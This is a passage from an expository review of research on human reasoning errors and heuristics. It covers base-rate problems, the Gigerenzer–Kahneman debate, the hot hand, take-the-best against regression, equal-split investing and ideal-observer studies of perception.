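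Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, replaced the percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined group of people. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the about 103 women who test positive have cancer. In their experiments, students reasoned correctly in 16 percent of cases with the usual percentages and in 46 percent with natural frequencies.

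Later research confirmed the improvement but found lower success rates. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 articles in a meta-analysis. They estimated that about 4 percent of people solve such problems when the numbers are presented as percentages, and about 24 percent when they are presented as natural frequencies. About three quarters of people therefore still fail with the better format.

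Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained the improvement by evolution. They argued that for most of human history, people learned about the world by meeting cases one at a time, so the mind should handle counts better than percentages. Other psychologists think that counts help because they show which groups are part of larger ones. Counts also make the arithmetic easier, since the solver only has to divide 8 by 103. All of these explanations imply that part of the error depends on how the information is presented, and that a better presentation can correct that part without changing the brain.

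The remaining failures are real errors, since the problem supplies all the information needed and the correct answer is not in serious dispute. How much they reveal about doctors at work is less clear. Doctors often see patients who already have symptoms, and for many of them 1 percent is far too low a starting probability. If about 26 percent of such patients had cancer, a positive result on the same test would mean a 75 percent chance of cancer. A doctor who treats the screening problem as a case from the clinic still gets it wrong, but the same habit could work quite well for patients who have symptoms.

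The wrong figure may also leave the decision unchanged. A doctor who believes the risk is 75 percent will order further tests, and so will most doctors who know it is 7.8 percent. The woman would suffer needless fear while waiting for the results, and a patient or doctor who went straight to drastic treatment could do lasting harm. The error rate doesn't measure how often either happens.

### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

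Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in a 1996 article, *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They objected that he had claimed credit for a finding they had published in 1983, that asking about frequencies reduces conjunction errors. They also denied that biases are confined to questions about single events, since some of their earliest demonstrations used questions about frequencies and still produced errors.

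In a 1983 experiment, students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, which includes every word in the first category, and the median answer was 4.7. The students were estimating counts, so the idea that probability does not apply to single events can't explain the result, and neither can the several meanings of "probable". The first group gave higher estimates because words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily.

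Their reply on norms was also strong. If no judgment about a single event could be wrong, we could not criticize a jury's belief about a defendant or a surgeon's belief about an operation. We may not know the correct probability that Linda is a bank teller, but we can still require a person's answers to be consistent with each other. The die experiment shows why consistency matters in practice, since people who violated it gave up a better chance of winning money.

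Gigerenzer's criticism of the explanations was stronger than his criticism of the findings. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a commentary on the exchange, Collins agrees with him that many of the proposed heuristics have weaknesses, but has much less sympathy for his attempt to discredit the findings. One weakness is that a word like "representativeness" cannot be used to predict when people will neglect the base rate or by how much.

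The prediction matters because people sometimes make the opposite mistake. As Kopp (2025) points out, psychologists have traditionally studied conservatism, the tendency to change one's mind too little when evidence arrives, with abstract problems about urns, but have often studied base-rate neglect with realistic stories. The starting proportions are easier to overlook in a description of a person than in an urn problem. Both biases could come from giving too much weight to whatever a problem makes prominent. There would then be only one fault to repair, even though a list of biases makes them look like two.

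### The hot hand

Researchers calculated the norms correctly for the Linda and mammogram problems but incorrectly in a famous study of basketball, and nobody corrected that mistake for three decades.

Basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky (1985), in *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, reported that 91 of 100 fans they surveyed believed this. The researchers tested the belief with professional game records and with an experiment in which college players took up to 100 shots each from positions where they made about half. For each player, they compared the success rate after three straight hits with the rate after three straight misses. The average difference was about 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and they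 concluded that the hot hand is an illusion in which people see streaks in random sequences.

The comparison assumes that, for a player with no hot hand, the two rates should be equal on average. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this is false for any finite sequence. Three flips of a fair coin show why. There are eight equally likely sequences, and for each we can calculate the share of flips immediately after a head that are also heads.

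| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | undefined |
| TTT | 0 | – | undefined |

Six sequences have a share, and their average is (1 + 1/2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42 percent. The coin is fair, and in the whole table 4 of the 8 flips that follow a head are heads, or half. The average is lower because each sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes, so the two flips that follow a head in HHH count for no more than the one in HTT.

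Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky averaged over players in the same way. For a player who takes 100 shots, makes half of them and has no hot hand, the expected success rate after three hits is about 46 percent, and the expected difference between the two rates is about minus 8 points. The players' difference of plus 3 points was therefore well above what is expected from chance alone. Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figures and estimated an average difference of about 13 points in favour of the hot hand.

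The fans were right, at least in this experiment, that the hot hand exists, a belief that textbooks had for years described as a fallacy. But the fans may still have exaggerated the effect. Those in the original survey thought that a player who makes half of his shots would make 61 percent after one hit and 42 percent after one miss. That 19-point gap after a single shot is larger than the corrected gap after three in a row.

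This case weakens the argument from bias because at least one well-known example of human error was largely the researchers' own mistake, so some of the others may be too. It also strengthens the argument, because expert statisticians made a mistake that is visible in a table of eight rows, and thousands of educated readers missed it. A mind that routinely checked such arguments would have caught it in 1985. Miller and Sanjurjo caught it using methods that had been available all along, so others probably missed it through inattention, not because finding it took reasoning beyond human ability.

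### Which classic biases have replicated

The core effects have mostly replicated better than the theories about them. The Linda effect reappeared in the 2021 test with 1,032 people, although the James effect did not. Researchers also gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the choices between gambles on which Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory, their account of decisions under risk, and the results replicated for 94 percent of the items. Framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, have also held up. Critics suspected that these effects arise because the usual descriptions leave out half of the information ("200 people will be saved" omits the 400 who will die), but DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found them even with full descriptions. Anchoring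 is robust in its classic form, according to a replication summarised in FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, but attempts to confirm what strengthens or weakens it have failed or given mixed results. One theory is that people adjust too little from the anchor, which predicts that those in a hurry will stay closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports four experiments with 898 participants that did not find this, and the anchoring effect vanished in two of them, which used less traditional ways of answering. This leaves open whether anchoring is a fault or, as some psychologists argue, an efficient use of thinking time.

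### Why an error rate is not an average loss

Replication shows that an effect is real under the conditions of the experiment, but not how often those conditions occur elsewhere. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1983 that they had constructed their problems to produce conjunction errors. They also observed that common things are usually representative of their category. A typical summer day is warm and sunny because most summer days are, so judging by resemblance leads to errors mainly in unusual cases.

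People do not always confuse what is typical with what is common, and most did not when the same researchers asked about the size of a class. The researchers asked one group of Stanford students which was more representative of the university's female students, a weight of 124 to 125 pounds or a weight above 135 pounds, and 68 percent chose the narrow range. They asked another group which of the two described more women, and 78 percent correctly chose the weight above 135 pounds.

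Tversky and Kahneman answered the charge that they had merely collected exceptions by describing the conjunction fallacy as an extreme symptom of a wider tendency to overestimate whatever fits a good story. They thought this tendency might be much more common than the fallacy itself. For example, an investor could put too much faith in a vivid forecast without breaking the conjunction rule. This is plausible, and the results from the congress of forecasters give it some support. But to measure how much people lose because of this tendency, researchers need records of real decisions with known outcomes.

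In a few experiments we can calculate the loss directly. In the die game, the shorter sequence turns up in the 20 rolls about 12.5 percent of the time, and the longer one about 8.1 percent. With a prize of $25, choosing the shorter sequence is worth about $3.12 on average, and choosing the longer one about $2.02. Roughly two thirds of the players chose the longer one, so players lost around 70 cents on average. An error rate of two thirds suggests more room for improvement than a loss of 70 cents out of a possible $3.12, though both describe the same behaviour.

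Errors may also become rarer as their consequences grow. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe a task in which a single player competes against a team of two. Everyone draws a poker chip from their own bag. The single player wins by drawing a blue chip, but the team wins only if both members draw blue. In their example, one team member has two blue chips out of ten and the other has eight, so the team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percent. If the single player also has two blue chips, the chance is 20 percent, and choosing the team gives up only 4 percentage points. If the single player has eight, choosing the team gives up 64. They report an earlier experiment of this kind in which 29 percent of adults chose the team when the single player was unlikely to win, but only 9 percent when the single player was likely to win.

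Twenty-nine percent of adults fail the first version, but most of them lose very little. The 9 percent who fail the second version lose far more each, so the error rate is a poor measure of how much room there is for improvement.

### Errors that some people avoid

A psychologist can mark an answer wrong only if somebody knows the right one. In all of these experiments, people had worked out the right answer, usually in writing and with plenty of time. The results therefore measure the gap between quick, unaided answers and the best answers people have found. The experiments cannot identify problems that no human can solve, because nobody would know how to score the answers.

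Modest help closes much of the gap. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, offered people small rewards for correct answers to the Linda problem and found significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. The error rate fell sharply when participants could consult each other, especially when groups grew from two people to three. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, in *Adieu Bias*, describe research in which a short explanation of the right strategy also improved people's reasoning on conjunction, base-rate and similar problems. These measures remove errors without enlarging the brain, so those errors are part of the design shortfall.

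However, help that works on one problem may not work on another. In the last of Marshall and Meins's studies, thinking aloud reduced adults' conjunction errors when they judged descriptions of people, but made no difference when they judged poker chips. The same adults tended to make both kinds of error, which suggests that the errors share a cause, though evidently not all of their causes.

Stanovich and West, whose work Sotala cited, studied who avoids which errors by comparing students' answers with their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. In work they reviewed in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), 29 of 150 students avoided the conjunction fallacy, and they averaged about 80 points higher on the SAT than the 121 who committed it. On logic puzzles and some statistical reasoning problems, the correlation between SAT scores and correct answers was roughly 0.35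 to 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

They took such correlations as evidence about which norms are correct. If the more able students tend to agree with the experimenters, the experimenters probably have the right answer, and the other students have not simply read the question in a more sensible way. This gives some support to the standard view of Linda, but less than it seems to, because the able students may be better at guessing what an examiner wants. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could say that these students had recognised the question as a test of logic.

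In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Stanovich and West reported almost no relationship between SAT scores and a second group of biases, including anchoring, framing and myside bias (judging evidence by whether it favours one's own opinion). Many of these experiments showed each student only one version of a problem. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar pattern in 1983. Students with advanced training in statistics did no better than beginners when each student saw only the conjunction or only its parts, and did better only when the wording made the relationship between the two obvious. Ability seems to help people apply a rule, but not recognise when they need it.

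These results count against the idea that every bias comes from a shortage of computing power. If too little mental capacity caused anchoring, students with more capacity should show less anchoring, and they barely do. These university students cover a narrow range of ability, since all of them reason far better than most animals and far worse than some imaginable machines. Within that range, they seem to lack a habit of checking their answers. A machine could lack that habit as easily as a person, and language models do show several of the same biases.

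An error that some people already avoid is evidence that others could improve within the human range. If the statistics graduates do better than the beginners, the beginners could improve, but this isn't evidence that anyone could do better than the best graduate. To argue that a mind could exceed the human range, a defender of the argument can point out that nobody avoids every error. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 20 biases, 30 percent of people avoid each one, and avoiding one makes a person no more likely to avoid another. The chance of avoiding all 20 would be 0.3^20, or about 1 in 29 billion, so there would probably be no such person on earth. In reality, people who avoid one bias are more likely to avoid others, which makes the chance higher, but the weak correlations that Stanovich and West found suggest that a person free of all of them would still be very rare.

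A machine with none of these biases would then reason better than any individual, even though each of its answers is one that some person could have given. How much better depends on how serious the 20 errors are. The machine would gain a little on each decision if most of the errors resemble the die game, but its advantage could be very large if several resemble the forecasters' mistake about Poland and the forecasts guide expensive plans.

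## Computer simulations: when simple rules match or beat complex models

Since the 1990s, researchers who study ecological rationality have run computer contests between simple rules and standard statistical methods to see which better predict facts about the world, such as which of two cities is larger. The simple rules have often won. These contests are the strongest evidence that ignoring information can improve a judgment. If human shortcuts work like the winning rules, they may leave little room for improvement, even where they violate the rules of logic or probability.

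### How take-the-best works

The best-known of these rules is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested on German cities in the 1996 article that LessWrong readers later discussed. It is a way of guessing which of two things scores higher on some quantity, using yes-or-no clues called cues. Whoever uses it first ranks the cues by validity, which is the share of correct answers a cue gives when it points to one option and not the other:

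validity = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

Suppose someone knows the populations of a few dozen cities. In 50 pairs of these cities, one city has a top-league football team and the other doesn't. The city with the team is larger in 43 of those pairs, so the validity of the football cue is 43 ÷ 50, or 0.86. The person now has to compare the populations of two unfamiliar cities, A and B.

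| Cue (invented values) | Validity | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
| Hosts major exhibitions | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.86 | yes | no |
| University | 0.75 | no | yes |
| Intercity railway station | 0.70 | no | yes |

The person starts with the most valid cue, which is whether a city is the capital. Neither city is, so they check the next cue, whether a city hosts exhibitions. Both do, so they move on again. City A has a football team and City B does not, so the person answers "A" and stops. They never look at the university or the railway station, both of which favour B.

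Other methods use all five cues. Tallying means counting the cues in favour of each city, and here B wins by two to one. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives each cue a weight that allows for its overlap with the others, then adds up the weighted cues.

People do not always use take-the-best. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants' choices moved towards the rule when feedback favoured it and away from it when feedback did not.

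### The contest on 20 datasets

One commenter on LessWrong suspected that the German cities had been a convenient choice. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published a much broader test using 20 datasets, on subjects including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Ten of the datasets came from a textbook on regression, so they are unlikely to have been chosen to make regression perform badly.

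For each dataset, a computer drew half the objects at random and used them to learn the order of the cues or their weights. It then took pairs from the other half and predicted which object would score higher. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results. "Fitting" is accuracy on the half used for learning, and "prediction" is accuracy on the new pairs, where guessing would be right half the time.

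| Method | Cues looked up | Fitting | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (one cue at a time, in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression described the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by 9 points on new ones, while take-the-best lost only 4. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess how take-the-best would do, experienced decision theorists consistently expected it to predict 5 to 10 points worse than regression, and none foresaw that it would win.

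But the victory was narrower than it looks. The researchers had converted most of the measurements into yes-or-no cues, for example by recording only whether a city's unemployment was above the median, which removed details regression could have used. Collins notes in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, a review of the book that contained the contest, that regression matched take-the-best, at 76 percent, when it could use the original numbers. Small samples also favour simple rules, and he points out that only two of the datasets had more than 100 examples, while many had between 10 and 30.

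The count of 2.4 cues also leaves out the work of ranking them. In a related test on 83 German cities with nine cues, each half of the data yielded about 800 pairs, so finding the validities meant checking about 7,000 combinations of pair and cue. Take-the-best ignores information when it makes a decision, but ranking the cues beforehand requires processing a good deal of information. A person might learn the ranking from experience or from other people, but the contest doesn't test how well they would learn it.

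Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues report that a Bayesian network, a model that estimates which cues depend on which others, beat take-the-best on these datasets by about 3 percentage points on average. It needed days of computing time. Such a small gain for so much computation supports the view that people lose little by using the simple rule, but it also shows that accuracy above 71 percent was possible.

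That limit has been calculated only for fitting, not for prediction. A method that memorises every combination of cues in the known cases, and which objects scored higher, makes the best possible use of those cues on those cases. It scored 85 percent on average. The cues don't contain the information needed to get the other 15 percent right, because objects with the same cues can have different values. Take-the-best scored 75 percent in fitting, 10 points lower. Not all of that gap is room for improvement, because part of what the memorising method learned was accidental and would not hold for new cases.

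*Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) made a larger comparison, using 63 datasets with 13 to 601 objects each, and found almost no difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods. After learning from half of the objects, logistic regression (a form of regression for either-or outcomes) was right 74.7 percent of the time, a decision-tree method 74.6 percent and take-the-best 74.3 percent. Even a rule that used the same single cue for every pair, and guessed when that cue didn't distinguish between the two objects, was right 73.4 percent of the time.

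Differences this small could mean that all of the methods are close to the best possible prediction, or that they are all missing the same patterns. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

Şimşek and Buckmann also explain why simple rules need so few examples. Suppose a cue is right 80 percent of the time, but the learner doesn't yet know whether it points to the larger object or the smaller one. After one informative example, the learner has an 80 percent chance of having the direction right. The chance of a correct answer on the next pair is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. After three examples it is about 74 percent, and more examples can't raise it above 80. Because most of the learning about a single cue happens in the first few examples, a faster learner has little to gain.

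### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula from statistics. Imagine a method learning from many different samples of the same size, all from the same source. On average, its error in predicting new cases has three parts:

expected squared error = (statistical bias)² + variance + noise

Statistical bias is the difference between the truth and the method's average prediction over all those samples. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern has statistical bias however many samples we average. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcomes, which no method can remove. A cognitive bias may raise or lower statistical bias.

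Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying flexibility to random samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days more closely. But moderately flexible curves best predicted the other days' temperatures, because the most flexible ones had also fitted chance variation in the sample. They also used invented temperatures with a known underlying pattern. A curve too simple to match that pattern predicted better than a much more flexible one that could match it.

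An invented case without noise shows how the balance depends on the amount of data. A simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 10/n, where n is the number of observations. A flexible model has no statistical bias and a variance of 60/n.

| Observations | Error of the simple rule | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| 100 | 4 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

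With 10 observations, the simple rule does better than the flexible model, even though only the flexible model describes the world correctly. The two are equal at 12.5 observations, and the flexible model does better from 13 onwards. The simple rule's error can never fall below 4, however much data there is.

The test on 83 German cities supports Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that ignoring information can improve predictions even when computing power is not a constraint. Nine cues can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage had a computer find the order that worked best on half of the cities. That order predicted less accurately on the other half than ranking the cues by validity did. The two methods differ only in the order of the cues, so the extra search made the predictions worse.

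Researchers using the same data disagreed about how to compare the methods. Nick Chater and colleagues found in 2003 that a neural network and other elaborate methods overtook take-the-best once they had learned from more than about 40 percent of the cities. But their test set included the cities the methods had learned from, which favoured methods that memorise. Brighton repeated the comparison but tested the methods only on new cities, and take-the-best won at every sample size. This is impressive for such a simple rule, but there were only 83 cities, so even the largest samples were small.

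### When take-the-best loses

Take-the-best treats each cue as if it were unrelated to the others. A "greedy" version of the rule allows for overlap between cues. It picks the most valid cue, sets aside every pair that this cue decides, and then finds the best cue for the remaining pairs. However, each new choice rests on fewer pairs than the last, so chance has more influence on it.

Gigerenzer and Brighton compared the two versions in two artificial environments, where they knew the true relationship between cues and outcomes. Take-the-best predicted better in the one where each cue in effect recorded whether an object had passed a different point on the same scale. In the other, which they call a binary environment, the cues were uncorrelated and each mattered more than all the later ones combined, and the greedy version predicted better.

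Take-the-best lost there even though a proof had seemed to guarantee that it suits such environments. When each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, as with the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, later cues can never overturn the first one that distinguishes between the options. Take-the-best then gives the same answers as the correct weighted sum, so it has no statistical bias. But it still has to learn the order of the cues from a sample, and its results varied more from sample to sample than its rival's did. The proof covered only bias, and this variance accounted for almost all of the difference in performance.

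Take-the-best can also lose the comparison when many cues are available. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues show that tallying benefits from more cues because later cues can correct the mistakes of earlier ones, while take-the-best has usually stopped before reaching those later cues.

No rule is best everywhere, and the no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning is a general version of this result. So a person who knows a good rule still has to recognise where it works. If people often use a rule in the wrong setting, they could do better by choosing rules better. Simulations that compare rules don't measure this possible improvement, because the researchers decide which rule to run on each dataset.

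### Splitting money equally

Investors face the same problem. In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to best balance expected return against risk. His method won him a Nobel prize, but Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that he split his own retirement savings equally. Finance researchers call this the 1/N rule, because each of N assets gets 1/N of the money.

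DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested the equal-split rule against 14 optimising models, including Markowitz's, on seven sets of investment data. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, each model was used to choose a new portfolio every month, based on the previous ten years of returns. No model was consistently better than the equal split.

The optimising models have to estimate far too many numbers from too little data. For 25 assets, Markowitz's method needs 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 measures of how each pair of assets moves together, or 350 numbers in all. Ten years of data contain only 120 monthly returns for each asset. With 50 assets, the method needs 1,325 estimates from the same 120 months. An optimiser that doesn't allow for error in its estimates puts the most money into assets that did unusually well in the sample,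 and much of that success was luck. The equal split estimates nothing, so it has no variance from estimation.

Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. That is 250 and 500 years, and no company's shares behave the same way for so long. An investor who has only past returns to go on will therefore never have enough information to make optimising worthwhile.

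This is probably the best example of a shortcut that a more powerful calculator could not beat by running the standard calculation faster. In Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary, the equal split came first of the 15 strategies on one measure of risk-adjusted return but fifth on another, the Sharpe ratio, behind four optimisers. Nobody knows how well the best possible strategy would have done. Investors can also use more than past returns. One who read company accounts and understood the business might forecast profits that no price history reveals, and the contest did not test how much a superior mind would gain from that.

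### Why beating rivals is not the same as being near the best

The winner of a contest may still be far from the best possible method, because a contest compares only the methods entered in it. In the invented case with 10 observations, the simple rule has an error of 5 and the flexible model an error of 6, but averaging their predictions gives a smaller error than either. The simple rule's predictions are off by 2 on average, so its squared bias is 4. The flexible model's predictions have no bias, so the combined prediction is off by 1 on average and its squared bias is 1. If the chance errors of the two methods are unrelated, the variance of the combined prediction is (1 + 6) ÷ 4, or 1.75. Its total error is then 2.75, little more than half the simple rule's. Even if the chance errors always moved together, the total would be just under 4.

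Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, found something similar in the real datasets. They started from the fact that ordinary regression has no prior, meaning no belief about the weights before it sees the data. It chooses whichever weights fit the sample best. A related method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

(misfit to the sample) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

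When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the penalty on large weights increases and the sample has less influence on the weights. Statisticians can interpret the second term as a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and θ as the strength of that belief.

Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the learner already knows which direction each cue points in, then made the prior infinitely strong. This shrinks all the weights towards zero but also makes them equal relative to one another. Only the relative weights matter when comparing two objects, because halving every weight leaves the same object ahead. The learner therefore just counts cues, a heuristic called tallying. The researchers derived take-the-best in the same way from a second kind of prior, a belief that cues don't overlap. Ordinary regression and the two heuristics are therefore extremes of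 a single family of models. Regression relies entirely on the sample, tallying doesn't use the sample's information about the weights, and take-the-best doesn't use its information about overlap between cues.

Parpart and colleagues then tested models between the extremes on the same 20 datasets that had made take-the-best famous. An intermediate model predicted best on each one. In the tallying version, they varied the training sample from 10 to 115 pairs, and intermediate models predicted best at every size. The best models gave the sample some weight, but less than regression does. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the world.

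Their simulations also weaken the original result for tallying. When both methods were given the cues' directions in advance, ordinary regression beat tallying. Much of regression's poor performance in the earlier comparisons therefore came from getting directions wrong in small samples, for example by estimating that larger houses sell for less. People would rarely make that mistake, because they know a lot about houses before seeing any data.

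A defender of heuristics can reply that Parpart and colleagues identified the best model only after testing many strengths of prior. Someone facing a new problem has to choose a strength beforehand, and estimating it from the same small sample adds variance. The theorem behind the claim that more information can only help also assumes that the prior is correct. A mind with a badly mistaken prior could do worse than one that counts cues.

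This reply has some force, but it only limits the result and doesn't reverse it. An intermediate model can beat both extremes without having exactly the right strength, just as averaging the two predictions in the invented case helped without being the ideal mixture. Extra computing power can also help a learner allow for its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) describes a version of take-the-best that draws 1,000 random samples of the settings the rule might have, given the data, instead of using just one. It did at least as well as the ordinary rule on four benchmark datasets. In the German cities test, by contrast, using the computer to find the best-fitting order made the predictions worse. Extra computation can therefore do harm when it is used to fit a small sample more closely, but usually not when it is used to weigh the possible explanations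 of that sample.

Neither result measures how far people are from the best method. A method could come second in all 20 datasets and be only a fraction of a point behind, and the near-tie in the 63 datasets suggests that the distance is often small. Parpart and colleagues also leave open which method the brain uses. If it uses heuristics because the intermediate models take too much computation, the gap is due to limited resources. If it already runs something like the intermediate models, psychologists may have mistaken a more sophisticated method for a simple one, and people would be closer to the best method than take-the-best is.

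### Few cases and many cases

When data are scarce, some of the error that looks like poor reasoning comes from a lack of information. Many different patterns fit ten observations about equally well, and no reasoner can tell from those observations alone which pattern is real. Even the best available method will have some error from statistical bias or variance, in addition to the noise. Extra computing power helps less, because a small sample contains little for a more elaborate method to find. A machine that analysed the same ten cases for a year, with no other knowledge, might do only slightly better than a person using a sensible rule of thumb.

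That machine could still have an advantage if it brought better knowledge from elsewhere. A prior summarizes what other problems have been like, so a learner with experience of millions of them may have a better prior than a person has. Researchers applied this idea in TabPFN, a neural network described in *Nature* in 2025, which they trained on a very large number of artificial datasets so that it could make predictions from small real ones. Comparing take-the-best with such a system on datasets of 10 to 30 objects would be a much harder test of the heuristic than comparing it with ordinary regression. If the system predicted much more accurately, there would be considerable room to improve on people who rely on similar heuristics, even where data are scarce.

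When data are plentiful, the best methods again predict better than simple rules, because extra data reduce variance but not a rule's statistical bias. Parpart and colleagues found this in a dataset of 22 houses and their sale prices, where take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training pairs but worse after 100. The 2019 paper reports the same pattern in a large dataset on mileage, where logistic regression was the most accurate method at every training size except the smallest. On the other three datasets, however, the probabilistic version of take-the-best was more accurate than logistic regression.

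The gap reopens partly because people can't remember and process enough data. Someone who has read 100 loan records could perhaps notice most of what they reveal about who repays, but nobody can hold 100,000 records in mind and estimate how 50 cues interact. A computer, or a person using one, can. The gap will be much smaller for decisions with few precedents. A government trying to predict whether a rival will go to war may have only a handful of comparable crises to learn from, and thinking faster wouldn't give it more.

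## Comparisons with the best possible performance

On a few tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible score and so measure the room for improvement directly, without inferring it from a list of errors or a comparison of rival methods. Some of these calculations ignore the time and effort that thinking takes. Others include them, and a score that looked poor may then turn out to be the best achievable.

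### Combining sight and touch

An ideal observer is an imaginary perceiver who receives the same imperfect signals as a person and makes the best possible use of them. Researchers measure how much error each of a person's senses produces on its own, calculate how well an ideal observer would do with those senses, and compare that with how well the person does.

In a well-known experiment from 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the size of an object that they could both see and feel. If each sense is right on average and the errors of the two are unrelated, the most accurate estimate is a weighted average. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the formula for the weights:

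weight of sight = (1/σ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here σ and τ are the typical errors (standard deviations) of sight and touch, and touch gets the rest of the weight. Because the errors are squared, a sense with half the other's typical error gets four times the weight. Suppose touch has a typical error of 4 mm, and sight has one of 2 mm in a clear view and 8 mm in a blurred one. Sight should then get 80 percent of the weight in the clear view and 20 percent in the blurred one.

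| Method | Typical error, clear view | Typical error, blurred view |
|---|---|---|
| Sight alone | 2.0 mm | 8.0 mm |
| Touch alone | 4.0 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Plain average of the two | 2.2 mm | 4.5 mm |
| Ideal weights | 1.8 mm | 3.6 mm |

In both views, a plain average is less accurate than the better sense alone, so combining the senses helps only if the weights are about right. The weights also have to change from moment to moment, because the reliability of sight depends on viewing conditions.

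People are good at combining signals from their senses. *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* describes an experiment in which Ernst and Banks added noise to what participants saw. The participants relied more on touch as sight became less reliable, and their judgments closely fitted the ideal model. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) studied two signals within the sense of touch. When someone holds a disk by its edge, the gap between thumb and finger and the way the curved edge presses into the skin both indicate the disk's size. Allen and Goldreich considered whether people use only the better signal, take a plain average or weight the signals by reliability, and concluded that people combine them optimally.

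In *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects* (Kirsch and Kunde, 2019), people used hand-controlled cursors to enclose objects on a screen. The results followed the general pattern of the ideal model but differed systematically from its numerical predictions.

When people match the ideal observer, they could gain almost nothing by processing the signals better. But the ideal observer is limited to the signals from the person's own eyes and fingers. A cheap calliper measures to a tenth of a millimetre, far more accurately than any weighting of sight and touch in the table.

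### Perceptual tasks where people fall short

People do worse than the calculated best on many perceptual tasks, which Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed in 2018. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* lists several examples. In a number of experiments on combining signals, people gave one signal too much weight. When they searched a display for a target and some locations paid more than others, they did not search in the most rewarding way. Both people and monkeys performed below the best possible level on a fairly simple task of sorting images into categories.

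A low score can result from using the wrong method or from using the right method imprecisely, and according to the same paper, none of the experiments it lists could distinguish the two. The difference matters for estimating how much room there is for improvement. A wrong method looks like a flaw in the brain's design, while imprecision may come from limited resources, since neurons are noisy and the brain would need more of them, or more time, to average the noise away.

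Most experiments also use only two possible answers, while everyday perception usually involves many, so they may understate how far people fall short of the best possible performance. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more than two. By comparing models of how people decided, they concluded that most of the information in the sensory signal is lost before it reaches the decision. For example, someone who sees a crowd of coloured dots and retains only which colour seemed most common has to guess among the rest if they learn that this answer is wrong. Someone who had kept the evidence for every colour could make a good second choice.

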